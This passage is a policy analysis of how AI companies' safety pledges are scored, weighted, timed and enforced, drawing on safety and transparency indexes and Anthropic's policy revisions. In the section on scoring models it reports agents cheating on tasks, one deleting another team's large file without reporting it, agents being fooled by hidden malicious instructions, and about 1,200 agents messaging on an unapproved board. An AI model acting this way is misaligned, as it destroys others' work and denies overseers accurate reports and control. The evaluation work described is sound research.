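The two most detailed scorecards are the *AI Safety Index* (2026) and *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The first is from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. The second is from Stanford CRFM and covers how much developers disclose. The Midas Project (2025) scored companies on one set of pledges, the Seoul commitments.

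For the Safety Index, the institute's staff gather evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. They use public material and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered for the July 2026 edition. Seven outside experts then grade the companies from A to F in the areas they know, weighting the indicators as they see fit. The institute averages the experts' grades in each area and then averages the six area grades.

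No company has earned better than a C+ in any of the four editions of the Future of Life Institute's safety assessment. In the first, in 2024, Anthropic ranked highest of six companies with a C, and Meta failed, according to *Future of Life Institute AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes IEEE Spectrum. For 2026 the institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on military use and on companies' responses to serious incidents, so the last two editions are fairly comparable. Between them, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and did not answer the institute's survey for the first time.

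For the Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton give AI developers a point for each of 100 indicators they meet. They ask each developer for a report on what it discloses, and search public documents if it doesn't send one. In December 2025 they scored 13 companies. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025, but the latest fall is hard to interpret. In 2025 the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them stricter, because they wanted companies to disclose useful information. The share of contacted companies that agreed to send a report also fell, from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025. Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI lost 14, but the totals don't show how much of that came from companies disclosing less and how much from stricter indicators. Scoring the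 same companies on both the old and the new indicators for one year would have separated the two effects.

The Midas Project's tracker, published in February 2025 just after the Seoul deadline for safety frameworks, is now mainly of historical interest. Ten of the 16 original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitments. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. Even the companies that had publicly fulfilled every part got a B- or worse, partly because the Midas Project found their risk thresholds vague. Each company got one grade for both whether it had kept its promise and how good its framework was, so readers can't tell from the grade how it did on each.

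### How far the scorecards agree

Eight companies appear in the latest editions of both large indexes.

| Company | Safety Index, winter 2025 | Safety Index, summer 2026 | Transparency Index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | 46 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | 35 |
| Google | C | C (2.01) | 41 |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | 31 |
| Alibaba | D- | D- (0.87) | 26 |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | 14 |
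| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | 32 |
| Mistral | Not scored | F (0.33) | 18 |

The two rankings of the companies are similar, with a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.79. This measure is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The formula is 1 − 6S ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of companies (here 8) and S is the sum of the squared differences between each company's two ranks (here 18).

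The two rankings differ most on DeepSeek, which is fourth of the eight companies for transparency and seventh for safety. DeepSeek releases its model weights, and developers that do so tend to score better on the Transparency Index. But it has no published safety framework, so it fails that part of the Safety Index. xAI has a framework, which puts it ahead of DeepSeek on safety, but it got no points for disclosing basic information about its models.

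The two scorecards agree partly because both teams rely mainly on what companies publish, so a company that publishes a lot will tend to do well on both. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks. IBM's score of 95 also doesn't mean that IBM is the safest developer, because the index measures only openness.

### Weights and rankings

A company's total score depends on how much each part counts. Suppose Alder writes excellent documents but has mediocre practices, while Birch has excellent practices but writes mediocre documents. Alder would rank above Birch only if documents counted for more than practices.

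| Company | Documents | Practice | Total, equal weights | Total, practice counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 90 | 50 | 70 | 63.3 |
| Birch | 60 | 75 | 67.5 | 70 |

Suppose Alder scores 90 for its documents and 50 for its practice, while Birch scores 60 and 75. Alder ranks first if the two categories have equal weight, and Birch ranks first if practice counts double, although neither company has done anything different. The order changes when documents count for about 45 per cent of the total. If w is the documents' share, the totals are equal when 90w + 50(1 − w) = 60w + 75(1 − w), which gives w = 25/55.

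Equal weighting is also a choice, because a review can weight either areas or indicators equally. The Safety Index weights its six areas equally, but one area has ten indicators and another has four. If an expert weights the indicators within each area equally, each indicator in the smaller area counts two and a half times as much as each one in the larger area. Wang and colleagues instead weighted every indicator equally when they scored companies on the 2023 White House commitments, so public reporting, with seven indicators, counted more than twice as much as securing model weights, with three.

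In the Safety Index, the order of two companies could depend on the weights. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) scored 0.88, just ahead of Alibaba at 0.87. They received the same letter grades in five areas, but in governance Alibaba got a D- and Z.ai got an F. Z.ai's lead must therefore come from small score differences that the letter grades don't show, and enough extra weight on governance would reverse it.

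Letter grades can also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is two hundredths of a point short of a C+. The institute gives the grade as a C+ in one place in its text but as a C in its table, so a reader of the table would think OpenAI had dropped a grade since the winter.

### Grades or pass marks

Grades carry more information than pass-or-fail marks, and they suit questions of quality, such as how demanding a threshold is. But they depend on the grader's judgement. The institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that every expert thought the company mediocre or that half thought it good and half thought it terrible. Publishing the highest and lowest grade for each area would show how far the experts disagreed without naming anyone.

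Grades can also hide a weakened promise. Anthropic got the best grade of the nine companies for its safety framework, a B-, yet one of the experts wrote that its retreat from its promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". According to the institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped such pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with this finding, probably rightly, but anyone looking only at the grades would have missed it.

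A stocktake can report separately on whether a company kept its pledge and how demanding the pledge was, without combining the results into a total. Journalists will total the marks anyway, so the review body could fix a set of weights before it sees any results, then also calculate the ranking under several other reasonable sets. It should describe one company as ahead of another only if the order holds under every set of weights.

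### Scoring what models do

Outsiders can score AI models as well as documents. On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests, with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the job.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of cheating by AI agents. Each agent does ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios across 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

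| Company | Safety Index, summer 2026 | Cheating rates of some of its models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1% |
| Anthropic | C+ | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 4.1%, Opus 5 14.1% |
| Google | C | Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
| xAI | F | Grok 4.7 50.9% |

The broad pattern matches the Safety Index, but scores also vary within companies, with Google's models ranging from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent. A company has only one safety framework to grade at a time, so a score for its documents can't warn a customer about a particular model. As eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) explains to business readers, the index does not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

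Results also depend on which behaviour is tested. In Gray Swan's test of hidden malicious instructions, Google's newest models were among the hardest to fool, with attacks succeeding 2.3 and 2.5 per cent of the time, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a translation of TechCrunch's report. Attackers fooled an Nvidia model 94.3 per cent of the time when they had 15 different attempts.

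The tracker's results don't directly show whether a company kept a pledge, because none of the main pledges promises a particular rate of cheating. Nor does a model's rate show whether the company tested it before release. The tracker could still help a reviewer, since its results might contradict a company's published claim about the same model, which would justify a closer look. A future pledge could also promise a specific rate, which outsiders could then check without seeing any company secrets.

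Such a pledge would need a much larger test. The range for Claude Opus 5.5, presumably a 95 per cent confidence interval, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. If Anthropic had promised a rate below 5 per cent, a reviewer could not say whether Opus 5.5, at 4.1, had met it. To confirm that it had, the reviewer would need a range whose upper end was within 0.9 points of the measured rate. The range narrows with the square root of the number of scenarios, so that would take more than 300 scenarios of similar variety instead of 25.

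Laboratory scenarios may also miss the worst behaviour. In the Hugging Face attack in July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, according to Faisal. OpenAI's latest models have the lowest cheating rates on the tracker. They may be better behaved, but 25 short tests of ordinary tasks would probably not reveal what a thousand agents do together. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. Cheating affects other scores too, since a model that cheats on a test can appear to have an ability it lacks.

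Gray Swan pays for the public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and the four models that ranked highest for cheating were all OpenAI's. There is no sign that these ties affected the results, and Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and environment. But it keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, which means outsiders can't easily repeat the tests. A review body that relied on these scores should have a second laboratory run a sample of the tests.

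### Does public scoring change conduct?

The best evidence on published scores comes from scores for governments. In *Politics by Number* (2015), Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons studied the US State Department's yearly report on human trafficking, which sorts countries into tiers. They found that countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report covered them, and that poor grades added to the pressure to do so. They argued that the grades create social pressure because officials care about how their country compares with others.

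The United States can withhold some aid from countries in the bottom tier, so reputation was probably not the only reason governments acted. Passing a law is also the easier part of fighting trafficking, as it was for money laundering in the research on FATF's grey list.

The Transparency Index offers some evidence from AI companies. All eight developers scored in both 2023 and 2024 improved, by 19 points on average. Much of the improvement in 2024 came from information that developers released during the scoring. On average, a developer's report covered 16.6 indicators on which the developer had published nothing before. This was a real change in conduct, but an easy one, since the companies mostly had to publish what they already knew. Participation fell the next year, which suggests that the effect may not last once a company decides that a low score does it little harm.

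Changes in whistleblowing policies are harder to attribute. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), OpenAI was the only company in the index that had published its full policy by July 2025, and it did so only after press reports about its restrictive contracts. A year later, Anthropic had published its policy too. The index had been marking companies down for not publishing their policies, but California had also passed a frontier AI law that protects whistleblowers.

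*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Belfer Center study published in November 2026 by Stephen Casper and colleagues, collected 1,120 findings about leading models from 449 outside evaluations. It counted 179 of them as significant risks, and for 154 of those (86 per cent) it found no public record of a specific and proportionate response by the company. Some companies may have fixed a problem without announcing it or crediting the evaluator, so most of these cases should be marked "not shown".

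### Gaming

Scored organisations learn to improve the score instead of what it measures. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder documented this in American law schools in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007). Some schools moved students with weaker test scores into part-time programmes that the ranking did not count, or encouraged applications from people they would reject, which made the schools look more selective.

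Scorers can also come under pressure to change results. The World Bank ended its *Doing Business* ranking of countries in 2021, after investigators found that staff had improperly changed data for China and several other countries. A review body that depends on companies or governments for money should expect similar pressure and keep a public log of every change to a draft mark.

AI scorecards have similar loopholes. Four companies in the Safety Index have no safety framework, but the institute says they still got slightly higher marks in that area for signing relevant commitments. One expert dismissed those commitments as "generic". A company can thus earn credit for a promise before it does anything to keep it, so a stocktake should give no marks for signing.

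Reviewers can make gaming harder by keeping individual test items secret, as Gray Swan does. The indicators for a pledge have to be public, because a company needs to know what it has promised.

### Objections from the companies

The most common complaint is that scorecards built on public information miss what companies do internally. When the Safety Index came out in July 2025, Google DeepMind told the Guardian that the index did not account for all of the company's safety work. This is true, and the institute largely concedes it. It says relying on public evidence makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It doesn't score the protection of model weights, because companies rarely disclose enough, and it has to assume that official reports are truthful.

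When companies complain that their scores are based on thin evidence, scorers reply that they asked the companies for information. The institute sends every company a survey, and *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies took part for the first time in the December 2025 edition. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI sent no answers in 2026. Companies that don't answer are in a weak position to make that complaint.

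But the institute publishes survey answers in full, so a company can't use the survey to show how it protects its model weights without also revealing this to potential thieves. Checking such promises requires an auditor who can keep the details confidential.

Companies outside the United States and Europe have another reason to object. The institute acknowledged in 2025 that it was scoring Chinese firms on self-governance and information-sharing, which matter less in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulated advanced AI. It now gives its experts a summary of the Chinese rules. Z.ai and Alibaba still score badly, and the institute says even those scores largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative. A stocktake avoids most of this problem if it scores each company only on the pledges it signed.

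Companies could also fairly object that the scorer is an advocate. One indicator in the Safety Index is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute itself, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company may have good reasons not to sign, and its refusal has no bearing on whether it kept its own pledges. The Transparency Index handled a potential conflict of interest better. Its co-author Kevin Klyman joined Google in October 2025. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team had finalised every score before then, Klyman took no further part, and a colleague reviewed his contributions.

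### Corrections and the evidence file

Each company should see its draft marks and the evidence for them before publication, and two or three weeks should be enough time to comment. Ranking Digital Rights, which scores technology and telecoms companies on their published privacy and free-expression policies, asks companies for comments on its preliminary findings. As in the Paris reviews, the company can comment on the draft but not block it, and the review body should publish the company's comments beside the final version.

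Companies will sometimes respond to the draft by publishing something new. The review body should welcome this, but still score the company on what it did by the deadline. If a company promised a report by March and publishes it in June, after seeing the draft, the mark should stay "not met", with a note that the report now exists. If the company releases a document from before the deadline that proves it ran a test on time, the mark can change from "not shown" to "met".

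Every mark should have an entry in a public evidence file. The institute publishes its grading sheets and the companies' survey answers, which is good practice, but its experts' reasons for a particular grade appear only in scattered quotations. An entry for one invented indicator might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Did the company publish a risk assessment before releasing the model? |
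| Mark | Not met |
| Evidence | Release notice dated 4 May; risk assessment dated 19 May; saved copies of both |
| Basis | Public documents only |
| Company's comment | Says that it gave customers a summary on 4 May |
| Reviewer's response | The pledge says "publish", and the summary went only to customers |
| What would change the mark | A public copy dated 4 May or earlier |

The last field takes only a sentence to write, but the reviewer needs a checkable reason to fill it in. It also gives the company a more useful way to respond than complaining about the score. The entry can list confidential evidence as withheld, as the standard form does. Outsiders can then dispute a mark by arguing about a particular document, or recalculate the ranking with different weights.

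## Setting the timetable, following up and handling changed pledges

A mark is useful only while it describes what a company is doing now. Countries report under the Paris Agreement every two years, and FATF's current round of evaluations should take six years, but leading AI developers release major models several times a year.

Anthropic's releases in 2026 show how much an annual review can miss. On 10 February the company published a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, according to its log of safety policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Suppose an annual review that month had covered Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, all mentioned in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), came out next, followed by Opus 5.5 in September, Mythos 5.2 in November and Fable 5.2 by the start of December. At least six major models would have come out since the review, with the next review still two months away.

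If a review body collects evidence every T months and publishes its findings D months later, the evidence behind its latest published findings is on average D + T/2 months old. For an annual review that takes three months to publish, that evidence is nine months old on average and 15 months old at most. If the body instead checks every release, releases come every two months, and publishing takes one month, the average is two months.

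### One slow review and several fast checks

Some things a reviewer examines, such as who may approve a release, change slowly, so examining them again for every model would be wasteful. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining periodic deep reviews, reviews triggered by a release or an incident, and continuous automated monitoring. A timetable for a stocktake of pledges might look like this, though the exact periods are a matter of judgement.

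| Review | When it starts | What it covers | When the finding expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | Every year | Governance, security and a sample of all the company's claims | After 18 months |
| Release check | Within 30 days of a major release | The standard form for that model | When the company replaces or substantially changes the model |
| Incident check | When a serious incident becomes known | The pledges that the incident bears on | When the company changes the safeguards involved |
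| Text check | When the company changes its pledge or safety framework | The old and new wording | When the next version comes into force |

The release check has to be small. If six companies each released six major models a year, they would need 36 checks. If each check took two reviewers one week, that would be 72 person-weeks of work a year, more than one full-time job. This is manageable only because the check is limited to the form and the most serious claims.

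A company shouldn't decide when its own check is due. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic promises to publish a new discussion of risk when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report. For some models that it uses only internally, it has 30 days from when it determines that the model is covered, so a slow determination delays the deadline without breaking the promise.

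Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had a trigger that was easier to check. It required new testing after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, or after six months of accumulated improvements to a model. An auditor could work out either date from the training records. A stocktake could use a similar rule for internal models. For public models, it could count any new name or version number as a release.

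Every finding should list its expiry date, the model version, and the events that would end it sooner. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar rule for the company's own safeguards, which it had to reapprove at least once a year. When a finding expires, the public page should show "expired" with the old mark and its date. If the company didn't send its form, the new mark is "not shown". The company shouldn't lose its mark because the reviewers were late.

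### Keeping a register of changed pledges

A company can rewrite its pledge between two reviews, so it seems best to keep a dated register with a copy of every version and to score each act against the version in force at the time. Reviewers can then catch breaches of wording that has since been replaced, without punishing companies for correcting mistakes. If a duty arose under an old version, the company should still have to perform it after the text changes.

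Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* changed often enough in 2026 to need such a register. Its change log lists five versions in less than five months. The last column below shows how a reviewer might label each one.

| Version | In force from | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | Drops the general promise to hold back unsafe models; adds regular risk reports | Weaker on pausing, stronger on reporting |
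| 3.1 | 2 April | Rewords the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; notes that Anthropic may still choose to pause | Mostly clarification |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review and approve the reviewers | Stronger |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear without comparing the texts |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Shows unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all with regular clearance; requires public notice of redactions | Weaker on internal access, stronger on disclosure |

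The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect most of its board.

Version 3.4 also narrowed the threshold for AI research. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway improvement, so the company would not count it as crossed if AI sped up the work but other factors slowed it by as much. But anyone who reads that Anthropic met the threshold in November needs to know which definition it used.

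### Anthropic's promise to pause

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards, grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), kept the risk acceptable. If a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic could not yet provide it, the company would not train any model that was equally or more capable, and would "pause training" of any model that reached the same capability.

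A footnote weakened all of this. Anthropic "might decide to lower" its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act.

Version 3.0 has no general promise to pause. Anthropic separates its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", meaning the industry recommendations. It still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models that could greatly speed up research:

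- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will delay until its own protections are as good.

Neither covers a close race in which one rival is careless, the case that worried Anthropic when it rewrote the policy. Both also depend on what Anthropic believes about other companies, so an outside reviewer would struggle to show that the policy required a delay. From version 3.1 on, Anthropic also made clear that it could pause in other circumstances, and in version 3.4 it wrote that it "would strongly consider" doing so. A reviewer could not check this, because no evidence could show that a company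 had failed to strongly consider something.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite in its announcement. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. More powerful models became available before longer laboratory studies finished. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards needed for the most capable future models. In the policy itself, the company added that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

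Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered safety commitments from any AI company worthless. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But competitors were also racing when Anthropic made the promise, and the promise was valuable to outsiders mainly because keeping it might one day put Anthropic at a disadvantage.

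Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic had let people believe that the promise was binding, despite the footnote, and worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without adding any transparency. They still preferred an open change to the alternatives, because they thought Anthropic would probably never have paused, and that keeping the promise while relying on the footnote would have given it a reason to play down the risk its models added. This is a reasonable defence of changing the text in public, but it is less reassuring about promises in general because it concedes that the original was unlikely to work.

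A reviewer would need several separate findings for this one change:

- The Seoul commitment to explain changes publicly is met, because Anthropic published its reasons at length.
- Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to "record any differences" in a change log. The entry for version 3.0 only calls it a comprehensive rewrite and links to the announcement, which never mentions pausing. A strict reviewer would mark this "not met". Anthropic itemised the much smaller changes in version 3.1.
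- There is no public evidence that a pause fell due under version 2.2 and that Anthropic skipped it. It had introduced ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. The promise to pause is therefore "not applicable" for the period, although an auditor might look further.
- The pledge is weaker than it was, and the register should give the company's reasons next to that finding.

Read literally, the Seoul commitments' clause on changes lets Anthropic edit its own policy to escape its Seoul promise to hold back dangerous models. If a review body takes the stricter reading, the promise still binds Anthropic after such an edit.

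The register would also put two dates side by side. On 10 February, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later it dropped that threshold and kept one much closer to the old policy's higher threshold, for dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Crossing the dropped threshold would have obliged the company to make a detailed case that it had controlled the risks of a model with harmful goals. It had already published a report on much the same subject, the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it wasn't obviously trying to avoid that obligation, but readers should be able to judge that for themselves.

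Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on the day it took effect. A pledge doesn't protect anyone when it matters if the company can weaken it overnight. A future pledge could let a company strengthen its text immediately but require 90 days' notice before weakening it. The old text would still apply to any model already in training. Companies would want an exception for emergencies, which seems fair if they have to disclose when they use it.

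### After a failed mark

FATF gives each country a short roadmap and a deadline. An AI company can fix most problems much faster than a government can pass a law, so the steps after a "not met" can be shorter:

1. Reply. Within 14 days of publication, the company accepts the finding or disputes it with evidence, and names an executive responsible for the repair.
2. Deadline. It gets 30 days to publish a missing document and 90 days to change a procedure, or until its next major release if that comes sooner.
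3. Re-check. A reviewer who did not write the original finding examines the new evidence. The company's statement that it has fixed the problem isn't enough.
4. Public status. A web page lists every finding as open, fixed and checked, overdue, refused, or closed by changing the pledge.

The original mark stays on the record because a company that tested one model too late can't undo the delay, even if it tests the next one on time. The status shows only what the company has done since.

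Anthropic's log has a small example of the last status. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month limit. It then extended the limit to six months, reasoning that rushed tests were worse. It also admitted that some tests had not established a safety margin mentioned in the policy, and replaced the margin with a more general requirement. The delay was harmless and the reason for the longer limit may well be good, but if the page showed "fixed", readers would assume that Anthropic had started to meet its original limit.

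Anthropic found and published these lapses itself. A review body should be more lenient about lapses that a company reports than about those a reviewer discovers, for example by allowing more time to fix them. Otherwise companies will learn not to look for lapses. If a company misses the deadline for a fix, the review body could write to its board, then issue a public notice to its customers, and finally remove it from the list of signatories.

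### Making a finding matter without a treaty

Those steps don't force a company to act, but several existing laws and contracts could make it expensive to ignore a finding or to have made a false statement.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025 comes closest to enforcing a company's own promises. It requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and, within 30 days of a material change, to publish the new version and a justification. It also prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about their compliance with their frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The Midas Project relied on this law in its complaint about OpenAI.

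The law has two weak points for a stocktake. First, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, based on Mowshowitz's revenue figure of $16.8 billion. Second, Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework, so it can probably weaken its Responsible Scaling Policy without triggering the duty to justify the change. A false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk could still be illegal wherever it appears.

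US consumer protection law prohibits deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission has used it against companies that broke their own privacy promises. A first offence usually leads to an order to stop the practice, and large penalties come only if the company violates that order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it. To use this law on an AI pledge, the Commission would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers and mattered to their decisions. That is easier for "we tested this model before release" than for "we will pause if necessary", since a promise about the future isn't false just because the company later changes its mind. This is another reason to word pledges so that companies must regularly state what they have done.

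Companies that sell shares to the public face stricter rules. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before listing in the United States. Once it takes effect, people who buy shares in the offering can sue over materially false statements in it, generally without proving intent to deceive. It had not taken effect when Anthropic filed its third amendment, *S-1/A-3*, on 17 November.

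Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of one paragraph in these filings, about the threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress:

| Filed | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice such an acceleration in time before |
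| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress; the line about current models was gone |

Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's newsroom or policy pages. A reader who followed only the safety documents would have missed one of the company's most important safety decisions that year. The safety report for Mythos 5.2, published the day before, states that this model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Both can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's overall direction.

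Securities law may have prompted this candour, but so may METR's review, or neither may have. METR published the review on 5 November, between the second and third versions, and found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in July. Securities law is also unsuited to some purposes because it protects people who lose money on shares. A company can satisfy it by warning investors in general terms that something may go wrong. In the filing, Anthropic wrote only that it was still "evaluating the implications", without naming the future models it had in mind or giving a date.

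With an annual stocktake, the reviewer might not ask about those implications until well into 2027. Under the timetable above, a declared threshold would count as a trigger, so the reviewer could immediately ask for dates for each measure Anthropic planned for this stage, such as logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for signs of misconduct by staff or AI systems.

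**Public buyers** can act without new laws. Brundage and colleagues want governments to write auditing requirements into their purchasing rules, particularly for health and defence. A contract could require a supplier to state that it has no overdue findings. In the United States, a contractor that knowingly makes false claims for payment can owe the government three times its losses. The rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million in 2022 to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity to federal customers. But few companies make the best models, so an agency will probably accept a supplier's excuses if the alternative is a worse product.

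Insurers could also read the findings, since they already ask companies about their precautions before setting a price. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and that public contracts require developers to carry explicit cover for those risks. A developer with an overdue finding might then pay more, or get no cover and lose the contract. But insurers know little about how often AI causes large losses, and a catastrophe would exceed what any of them could pay. Insurance is likely to help most with ordinary harms such as data theft.

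### What happened in the chemical industry

The best evidence on pledges without penalties comes from the chemical industry. In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's reputation suffered badly, and in 1988 the American trade association made its Responsible Care programme a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution, accidents and transport. They assessed their own progress, at first with no outside check, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

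Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the US government's Toxics Release Inventory, to which plants above a certain size must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They estimated each plant's expected emissions, weighted by toxicity, from its size and line of business, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate. They compared members and non-members from 1987 to 1996.

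Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. Members did not improve faster than non-members after the programme started, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. A poor performer could share in the programme's reputation while leaving the expense to others. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

Their study was not an experiment, and companies that joined may have differed from those that didn't in ways the data don't show. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), using data up to 2001. They found that members' plants emitted about 16 per cent more toxicity-weighted air pollution than comparable plants outside the programme.

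Sanctions may also affect who joins. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), by Lenox and Jennifer Nash, compared four trade association programmes and suggested that such programmes tend to attract the worse polluters unless they can expel members for misconduct. Removal from the list of signatories is therefore probably worth including as a penalty in an AI pledge, even though it looks mild. The American chemical association later required its members to have outside certification.

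King and Lenox could do their study only because the law made members and non-members report the same figures. Nobody can yet do a similar study of AI companies, though the reports California now requires are a modest start. A stocktake would make such a study more feasible if it collected the standard form from developers that hadn't signed the pledge as well as those that had.

But in another 2013 paper, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. One plausible explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. AI companies likewise have their own reasons to protect their model weights from theft, but much less reason to hold back a profitable model when most of the danger falls on other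 people. A review body with few sanctions should therefore save them for pledges that mainly protect people outside the company.

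## Reviewing governments' own AI pledges

Governments brokered most of the company pledges and have made their own at four AI summits and at the United Nations. No review body checks whether governments keep their pledges. Company stocktakes depend on some of these pledges, because the stocktakes need governments to run testing institutes, share findings and protect secrets.

### What states have promised

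| Meeting | Who took part or signed | Who stayed out | Promises a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | – | Meet again in 2024; support a shared scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU (statement on safety science); 27 countries and the EU (ministers' statement) | China attended but did not sign | Cooperation between national safety institutes; proposals on severe-risk thresholds for the next summit |
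| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | The United States and Britain | Almost none |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China | – | Almost none, apart from voluntary schemes for sharing tools and knowledge |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva, July 2026 | Open to all UN members, with no treaty to sign | – | Meet every year; discuss reports from a new scientific panel |

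Most of the other commitments rest on verbs such as "recognise", "encourage" and "promote", so a reviewer should leave them unscored.

Governments have mostly kept the few concrete promises they made. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that Britain published the scientific report in January 2025 with contributions from 33 countries. Several countries' institutes jointly tested AI agents in 2025, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The UN panel released a preliminary report five days before the Geneva dialogue opened.

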